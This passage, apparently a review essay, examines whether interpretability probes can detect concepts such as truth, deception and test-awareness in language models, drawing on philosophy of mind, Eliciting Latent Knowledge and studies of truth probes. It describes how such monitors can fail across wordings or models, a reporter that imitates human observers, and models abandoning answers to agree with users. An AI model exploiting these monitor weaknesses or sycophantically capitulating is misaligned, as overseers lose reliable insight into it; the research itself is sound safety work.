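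The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 0 and 6, because their average is the center of the circle, which is on every line. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give only a weak signal. Using several circles with the numbers in different orders helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

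McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza, which had seemed to be two realizers of modular addition, are versions of one algorithm. Researchers have found both in the same network.

The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem from number theory. To find the remainder when 14 is divided by 12, we can divide 14 by 3 and by 4 instead. Both divisions leave a remainder of 2. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, those that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both groups, so it is the answer.

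According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with less exact groups. Each neuron responds to its inputs in a wave pattern with a certain frequency, and is active only when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. The neurons for different frequencies then jointly pick out the answer. For inputs a and b, the score for a possible answer k is approximately the sum, over the frequencies f that the network uses, of

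cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

If k is the correct answer, every term is 1. With n = 12 and only frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.87, a margin of only 0.13. Adding frequency 5 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbors' scores to 0, and no wrong answer scores above 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons behave this way, the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of n.

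They tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including both clock and pizza networks. In most settings, replacing the neurons' responses with fitted waves did not make the networks less accurate. The later layers of the clock and pizza networks needed an additional kind of wave, so the simplest version of the account is not true of every neuron.

### The level of description

Whether modular addition is multiply realized in these networks depends on how much detail we include. Practically every trained network has different weights. Networks also combine their two inputs in at least two ways, multiplying or averaging, but their groups of neurons all narrow down the answer by the same method. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures and compile into different machine code.

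By Polger and Shapiro's criteria, the clock and the pizza are a better case of multiple realization than the corkscrews with colored handles, because the two networks get their answers differently, one by multiplying and the other by averaging. Shapiro has argued, however, that realizers that differ in how they work will share only dull generalizations, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. The equivalent here would be that all these networks add correctly.

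The networks share more than that. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies rises with the logarithm of n in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks alike, so someone who had studied only clock networks could have predicted this for the others. Other findings don't carry over. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication in the clock to attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions, but the pizza networks had fixed, uniform attention.

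This suggests choosing a level of description by what we want to predict, rather than by taste. Among networks that do modular addition, findings about the number of frequencies generalize from one network to another, but findings about the role of attention do not. Similarly, some findings about networks that represent deception should generalize and others should not. We therefore can't usefully answer whether deception is one kind across networks until we say what we want to predict.

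### When a probe meets another realizer

Kim's point about jade also applies to probes, although Kim doesn't make this connection. Just as millions of pieces of jadeite are no evidence about nephrite, a probe's accuracy on the one realizer in its training data, however high, is no evidence about another realizer.

This failure can also leave no sign in the probe's output. The toy probe from earlier used the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and classified an answer as deceptive if its score was above 4.7. Suppose the network represents deception along d in conversations, but in the third number of the vector when it writes code. An honest piece of code has the vector (1, 2, 5) and a deceptive one has (1, 2, 9). Both score 2.2, so the probe classifies both as honest with a probability of 92%.

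Evidence from real models shows that this caution is needed. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and those on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 ways, keeping the task text the same.

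When Noël kept the wording and changed the tasks, the directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Changing the wording lowered the cosine to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording also determined whether probe scores tended to rise or fall with model size. Across four models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Consistent differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

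These results don't show that the models have many different states for recognizing a test. Subtracting averages also picks up other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as vocabulary, so every direction could contain the same state mixed with different irrelevant features. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, which is consistent with this possibility. Noël limits the conclusion to the measurement method and does not say whether models represent being tested. The correlations and the 0.8% figure come from one family of models, but tests on two other families showed the same general pattern with different numbers.

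Under either explanation, a direction found with one wording is unreliable for another. Using many wordings would help, but collecting more tasks wouldn't, because the directions hardly changed with the tasks. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take at least nine wordings.

A method can also fail to transfer between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes for the same concept in six models, reading the activations at the last word fragment of the prompt. In five models, the probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest, so probing only the layers that worked best in the other five would have missed the concept.

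Causal effects vary between models too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deleted a direction for capitulation (flipping an answer) from three models. Two models did not change, and the third flipped its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. The third model's direction had also predicted capitulation best, with a validation score of 0.778 against 0.710 and 0.632 for the other two. So the three models may represent capitulation in the same way, and the two weaker directions may have missed it.

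Sometimes the variation comes from the researcher's tools. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders, which split activation vectors into features, can learn different features from the same model and data if their training starts from different random numbers. In one large example, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. This mismatch means that a feature from a single run may not be a natural unit of the model. It can't be a case of multiple realization, because the model was the same each time.

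Time is another source of trouble, because a model's behavior can persist while the activations that a monitor reads change.

### Using causes to predict new behavior

Kim ties projectibility to causes. We can generalize from one piece of jadeite to another because they share the microstructure that makes them green. If this is right, a measurement based on what causes a network's behavior should carry over to new inputs better than one based only on correlation.

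In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues used language models' internal variables to predict whether the models would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They first intervened on the models to find variables that the models relied on for a task. In one method, they then checked whether these variables still played their causal role on a new input. In another, they made the prediction from the variables' values. Both methods did better than predictors based on features chosen without regard to their causal role, when tested on inputs that differed from those used to develop the predictors.

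This supports causal methods in general, but it concerns correctness, which researchers can check against known answers. It also does not resolve Kim's worry. A causal variable found on one set of inputs may stop mattering on another if the network switches mechanisms, as a network that contains both the clock and pizza algorithms might. The first method tests for this, whereas an ordinary probe gives a score either way.

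### Do networks converge?

Multiple realizability would be a smaller problem if networks that learn related tasks arrived at similar internal solutions, whatever their design or starting point. McCracken and colleagues call this idea the universality hypothesis.

Neuroscience offers an encouraging parallel, since researchers study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim and John Bickle argue that this would make little sense if brains realized vision in radically different ways. Aizawa objects that multiple realization does not rule out useful comparisons between species. Both can be right, because two brains may be similar enough for some inferences and too different for others.

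Research on modular addition shows how hard it is to judge whether networks converge on the same method. One group of researchers proposed a universal method for a family of tasks that includes both modular addition and combining permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Another group then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. Together with the clock and pizza methods for modular addition, this made universality seem untenable. McCracken and colleagues revived it by describing all these networks more abstractly, which showed that some apparent differences between the networks were differences in how researchers had described them. Their evidence covers the two ends of the family, and they leave the tasks in between for future work.

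The boldest claim of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They suggested this happens because all the models are modeling the same world. The evidence comes from measures of similarity, such as whether items that one model places close together are also close together in another.

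*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that scores on these measures tend to rise with network size, even when the networks are no more similar. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that networks converge in overall structure. The networks still had similar near neighbors for each item, so the paper replaced the hypothesis with a weaker one.

A probe trained on one network can fail on another even if the distances between activation vectors are the same in both. Suppose a second network has the toy network's activation vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y, z) becomes (−y, x, z). The honest vector (1, 2, 5) becomes (−2, 1, 5), and the deceptive vector (4, 6, 5) becomes (−6, 4, 5). They are still 5 apart, but the original probe gives both the same score, −0.4. A researcher with examples from both networks could find the rotation and correct for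 it, or train a new probe. Convergence would make either task easier, but someone would still have to do it for each network and check the result.

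## Whether the network's category is the human one

Even when a network uses a state that predicts a concept and works on new inputs, that state may represent a related concept rather than the one people have in mind. For example, a network can learn to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, as Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He thinks networks probably learn both human concepts and non-human ones, which may include textures that help to classify images but that people don't use. Boge, whom Freiesleben discusses, argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which serve the function of a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

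Imagine a language model with a state that is active for true sentences and also for widely believed false ones:

| Sentence | True? | Widely believed? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Active |
| Maine is the US state closest to Africa. | Yes | No | Active |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | No | Yes | Active |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | No | Inactive |

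If the state stands for truth, the model is wrong about lightning, but if it stands for "true or widely believed", the model has made no mistake. Teaching the model the facts about lightning should turn the state off for the myth only in the first case, since the myth would still be widely believed.

### The disjunction problem

A simple causal theory of content holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Fodor's best-known objection concerns someone who sees a horse on a dark night and thinks it is a cow. We want to say that the thought represents a cow and is mistaken. But horses on dark nights also cause such thoughts, so the simple theory implies that the thought represents "cow or horse on a dark night" and is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement.

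Appealing to correlation doesn't help, as Fodor (1984) argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Suppose cows cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of a thought, and horses on dark nights cause the other 5. Then "cow" fits the cause 95% of the time, and "cow or horse on a dark night" fits it every time. If a thought's content is whatever correlates best with it, the content will always be the longer description.

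A theory of content must allow for error because being right or wrong is part of having content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. Harding's misrepresentation criterion imposes the same requirement.

A similar problem arises because the cow causes the thought indirectly. The cow causes a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes the thought, so a theory must explain why the thought represents the cow and not the pattern. A language model receives only text, and Williams and colleagues point out that its states might represent things in the world or only the grammar and statistics of words.

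Fodor's own solution, from 1987, was that horses cause "cow" thoughts only because cows do, while cows would cause them even if horses didn't. A thought's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports an objection by Adams and Aizawa that a microelectrode could produce the same brain state even if cows couldn't. Steering is the equivalent in a network, though the encyclopedia doesn't mention it. It can activate a state regardless of what the state normally responds to, so Fodor's condition would rarely hold there either.

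### Content from training

Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, hold that content depends on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favored earlier hearts for doing so. A damaged heart still has this function, so something can have a function and fail to perform it. On one version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

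Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection because training shapes the weights to reduce the network's errors. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning through feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers what this implies for language models. During pre-training, a model guesses the next word of a text, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights that led to a wrong guess. Some models are then fine-tuned with a second network, which scores their answers in place of human reviewers.

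Whether the state in the table represents "true" or "what people would assert" depends on the training. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. If many writers repeat the myth about lightning, a state that is active for the myth improves the predictions, so that activity is a success. The state's function then fits "what people would assert" better than "true". Fine-tuning that penalizes the myth would make the same activity a failure, but reviewers will penalize the myth only if they know it is false.

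Two networks with identical weights could therefore represent different things because of their histories. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which lightning accidentally creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. Classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's states have no content, because they have no history of selection. Shea replies that they would acquire content as Swampman learned from success and failure. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that this makes Shea's theory suitable for language models, which learn but did not evolve.

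Fodor objected to the view that training determines a mental state's content. Suppose a student learns "cow" from cows alone and later mistakes a horse for one on a dark night. If that horse had appeared during training, it would have caused the same thought. So the training established a response to "cow or horse on a dark night" as much as to "cow". Fodor rejected the reply that a teacher would have corrected the student, because a theory meant to explain how mental states get their content can't rely on the teacher's intentions.

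The reply works better for networks, which Fodor wasn't discussing, because a learning algorithm corrects errors mechanically, but it corrects them against labels. If someone labeled the lightning myth "true", the algorithm would not correct the response, so the reply supports "labeled true" as the network's concept at least as well as it supports "true".

### Content from causal role or structure

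Another proposal is that a state's content depends on its causal role. If that role includes everything the state actually does, the state again can never be wrong. The state in the table is active for the lightning myth, so responding to that myth would be part of its role, not an error. Some functionalists consider only a state's normal role, but then something else has to determine which cases are normal.

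How later layers use the state can still help us decide whether it represents "true" or "widely believed." Suppose a user asks where to shelter after lightning has struck a tree. If the state leads the model to recommend that tree, the model is treating the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice as a fact, and the state plausibly represents "true" but is sometimes wrong. If the state affects only what characters in stories say, "widely believed" is a better fit.

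Content might also come from relations among states, as it does from relations among the marks on a map. A sentence and its negation are never both true, but the state in the table is active for both "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is widely believed, and "Lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice", which is true. Checking such pairs can show that the sentences that activate a state aren't exactly the true ones, but the state might still represent truth in a model that is inconsistent, as people often are.

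Even a perfect match of relations would not settle what a network's state represents. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, and "A or B" is false only when both are false, so swapping "true" and "false" everywhere turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". Negation works as before. A state for falsehood can therefore have the same pattern of relations as a state for truth, unless we already know which operations stand for "and" and "or". Discussing the Platonic representation hypothesis, Landau and Keren argue more generally that even if different networks arrange the same items in similar ways, this doesn't show what their states represent or when they are wrong.

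These ideas can be combined. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that content requires both a natural relation between a state and the world and a function acquired through selection or learning. On this view, the state in the table can be mistaken, but whether it is mistaken about lightning still depends on what training rewarded.

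### The direct translator and the human simulator

The same ambiguity affects attempts to train a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

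Footage can show the diamond in place because it is safe, or because a robber has taken it and tampered with the camera. A predictor that correctly predicts the faked footage must have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

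Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator can find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the plan would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
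|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label only cases they understand, so the training data leave out convincing fakes. Both reporters answer every training example correctly, so they have the same loss. A million more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both would answer those correctly too.

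Adding convincing fakes gives the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator if people label the fakes from the footage. If the fakes fool people into mislabeling 10 of 1,000 examples, the human simulator reproduces all 10 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong for 10 correct answers.

Labels from someone who knows more than the observer can expose some reporters that imitate people, but not all. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. An operator secretly exploits number 9 and labels the result, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer will make mistakes in training. If the reporter instead imitates a person who checks all 100, it will avoid those mistakes but still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

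Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to teach people what the predictor knows. However, learning this in a form people can understand may take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond", and it would be unclear how to use it to answer questions about diamonds.

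Researchers could also favor some reporters over others even when their answers agree. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding those whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator could get this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

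These are possible failures, and it isn't clear which reporter ordinary training would find. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample.

### Natural latents

A direct translator needs the human variable to be a function of the predictor's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that such a function must exist under certain conditions. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are variables that they infer rather than observe. They also agree on how to divide the observations into parts, say X₁ and X₂.

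A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone determines Λ, so no uncertainty about it remains: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two small patches from a photograph of a bicycle that is either red or blue. Each patch may also show a scratch, and the scratches are independent. The bicycle's color is a natural latent because we can learn it from either patch and, once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one patch from the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is also a natural latent, for well-separated regions of the gas.

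The theorem states that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's:

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) = 0

Both patches contain the color, and Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so the color can be recovered from that latent. This is true even if Bob uses a more detailed variable, such as the color together with whether the first patch has a scratch.

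Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use either patch as his latent, because once he knows one patch, the other can't add to what he knows about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each patch must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, a small amount of uncertainty may remain in the translation.

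Wentworth and Lorell prove this for ideal agents, but their evidence that it matters for real networks is indirect. They cite the human concepts that researchers seem to find in networks, the success of merging networks, and the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported. None of this evidence measures mediation or redundancy in a trained network, and later work weakened the case for convergence. The theorem also requires a person and a language model to assign the same probabilities to the same texts, which is unlikely. It doesn't limit how complicated the translating function is, so the function could exist but be too hard to find.

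Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the vault, but the guarantee can also fail there, where we need it most. When nobody has tampered with the vault, the early and late parts of the footage both show whether the diamond is there, so its presence is nearly redundant. If a robber has left a perfect fake, neither part shows the theft. The predictor may still have a variable for the real diamond, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

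### Comparing a model's category with human labels

Experiments can show where a network's category departs from the human one. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Yoon Pyo Lee (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, treats contradictions and paradoxes. Lee began with 17 cases, including a figure that is both a square and a circle and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case had one standard wording, three rewordings and a similar but coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising an open conceptual question).

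The model gave the expected label 55.3% of the time. It called 58 statements paradoxes, including 31 of the 32 real ones, 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. It separated coherent statements from the rest with 82.4% accuracy, but calling every statement "not coherent" would have scored 80%.

Lee then trained linear probes on the activations just before the model answered, keeping all five versions of a case together so that no probe was tested on a rewording of its training examples. The probes for coherence did best at layer 18, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.79. Guessing would score 0.50, and classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 0.54. Probes for the model's own judgment, whether or not it was correct, reached 0.92 at layer 17. This suggests that the activations follow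 the model's category more closely than the human one, but the 0.92 is unstable because the model called only 12 statements coherent.

The model's errors suggest a broad category, which Lee describes as something like "this statement resists an ordinary coherent reading". People divide such statements more finely. The model may have learned this broad category from training data in which people often respond to puzzling claims with "paradox". The probes might also be detecting something about how Lee wrote the controls, since every coherent statement was a control.

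A network can label things differently from people and still have the same concept, just as someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept of a cat. When *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* had 150 people sort its images into 18 invented classes, the majority's choice matched the intended class only 63% of the time, partly because people had trouble telling clean edges from fuzzy ones.

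Lee does not claim that Gemma has a concept of impossibility. For Lee, whether the structure in its activations counts as a concept depends on three things: if it generalizes to new systems of rules, if it holds up across subjects and models, and if it helps cause the model's judgments. The experiment did not intervene on the activations, so it could not test whether the structure helps cause the judgments. For future work, Lee suggests describing artificial worlds in the prompt, each with its own rules about what is possible.

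## When a representation counts as a belief

A network could share the human concept of truth and still believe nothing, because believing a claim means taking that particular claim to be true. Let p be the false sentence "Cakes bake best at 450 °F" (the usual temperature is 350 °F). A language model can be related to p in several ways, which lead to different behavior:

| The model | Expected behavior |
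|---|---|
| represents p | It can translate p and distinguish it from a sentence about 350 °F. |
| represents that p is true | It can also answer "true" when someone asks it to judge p. |
| represents that Alice holds p | It predicts that Alice will set her oven to 450 °F. |
| believes p | It writes 450 °F into its own recipes and oven software. |

To write dialogue for Alice, the model must represent p and represent that Alice believes it, but it need not represent p as true. It could also tag p as true and use the tag in true-or-false quizzes but ignore it when writing recipes. If beliefs must guide action in general, a tag with such limited use is not yet a belief. A single answer can't show whether the model believes p, because a model that answers "450 °F" may believe it, be speaking for Alice or be lying.

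### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns each a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria for counting such a state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

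Accuracy requires the tag to be right about most things the model should know. If true beliefs don't help explain why a model performs well, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Researchers measure accuracy on settled facts by counting correct tags or by penalizing misplaced confidence. One common penalty for giving a true sentence a credence (degree of confidence) of x is (1 − x)², so a credence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 and a credence of 0.6 receives 0.16. But settled facts are also easy to look up and widely accepted, so a state that tracks either property will score well. Truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023 were accurate on plain statements but failed the coherence test when the statements contained "not".

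Coherence requires a model's credences in related sentences to be consistent with each other, and rewordings of a sentence to receive the same credence. Otherwise we couldn't say how the model represents the world. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent but inaccurate about the real world.

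Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because researchers want to read a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves, so a method developed on known facts has to work on those questions too. Researchers can test for uniformity by, for example, training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about arithmetic.

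Use requires the model to rely on the tag as one relies on a belief. Suppose an experimenter changes a model's tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. The model should now prefer a newspaper to an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the expected change also depends on the model's goals. For grammar, changing the state for "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is".

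Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some directions that satisfy uniformity but not use, and others that satisfy use but not uniformity. They extracted general directions from many kinds of true and false statements together, then looked for specialized directions that worked for only one kind. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along the specialized directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along a general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction may be a mixture of specialized ones that the model uses separately. The test favored the specialized directions, because most of them came from factual statements like those in the questions.

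### A small coherence check

Suppose p now stands for "It will rain on Saturday" and q for "It will rain on Sunday". A probe reads these credences from a model:

| Sentence | Credence |
|---|---|
| p | 0.7 |
| not-p | 0.3 |
| q | 0.2 |
| p or q | 0.6 |

The credences for p and not-p add up to 1, as they should. But "p or q" is true whenever p is true, so it can't be less likely than p. It also can't be more likely than the two credences added together:

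0.7 ≤ P(p or q) ≤ 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9

The probe's value of 0.6 for "p or q" is too low. Someone who bet according to these credences would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is true, and sell a similar ticket on "p or q" for 60 cents. The bettor would lose 10 cents if it rained on Saturday, because both tickets would pay a dollar, or if it stayed dry all weekend, because neither would pay. If it rained only on Sunday, the bettor would owe a dollar on the ticket they sold and lose $1.10 in total.

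Checking negation alone would miss a probe that reads falsehood as truth. Suppose the model's real credences are 0.7 in p, 0.3 in not-p, 0.2 in q and 0.76 in "p or q", which are coherent. A probe that reads them backwards gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.24. The values for p and not-p still add up to 1, but "p or q" is now less likely than either p or q.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn human mistakes. To avoid this, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to search for a model's knowledge. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

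1. Turn each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation vector for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize this loss, averaged over all pairs:

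[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is needed because a probe could otherwise minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for every input. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both are 0.5.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same prompts, which suggests that the model still carried information about the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

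Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question, has zero loss, because the two values add up to 1 and the smaller is 0. A probe can reach zero loss in the same way using any yes-or-no property of the questions. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested that experimentally.

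"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert and included her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, much as the human simulator reports what an observer would think.

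In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies. The prompt never stated her answer to the final question, but when that question was about a company, almost half the CCS probes predicted her answer.

These probes may have found a state that represents Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possible explanation for the movie reviews, that the probe detected whether Alice's word and the answer's word were the same. Under either explanation, coherence alone can't distinguish the model's view from a character's. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

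### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained with labels, on a model called LLaMA 30b. They tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements were true. For the last column, they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data:

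| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 (last) | 83% | 41% | 53% |

The probes had evidently learned something that goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in many negated ones.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in models' activations that separated true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence structures. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, they also tested whether the model uses such directions, by changing the activations along them and checking whether its true-or-false judgments changed. But the direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statements without having a single feature for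 truth.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is universal*, explained the failure under negation with two directions. One separates true from false in every sentence. The other does so in plain sentences and reverses under negation. A simplified version looks like this:

| Statement | True? | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
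| The sun orbits the earth. | No | −1 | −1 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth. | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun. | No | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the first two statements can use either direction. If it uses the one that reverses under negation, it will get both negated statements wrong. A classifier that accounts for both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

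### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that this two-direction account depends on the layer. They trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In deeper layers, the general direction was dominant.

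Probes did worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested them on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these claims had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original. With such instructions, however, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so some of the low scores may come from claims that the model couldn't assess either.

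Ying and colleagues found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did barely better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general direction existed, although training on most of the kinds individually didn't recover it.

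The result for agreement with users needs some caution, because a model that changes its answer for someone with a PhD may have been persuaded. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected the changed answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before it was trained for conversation and 0.62 afterward.

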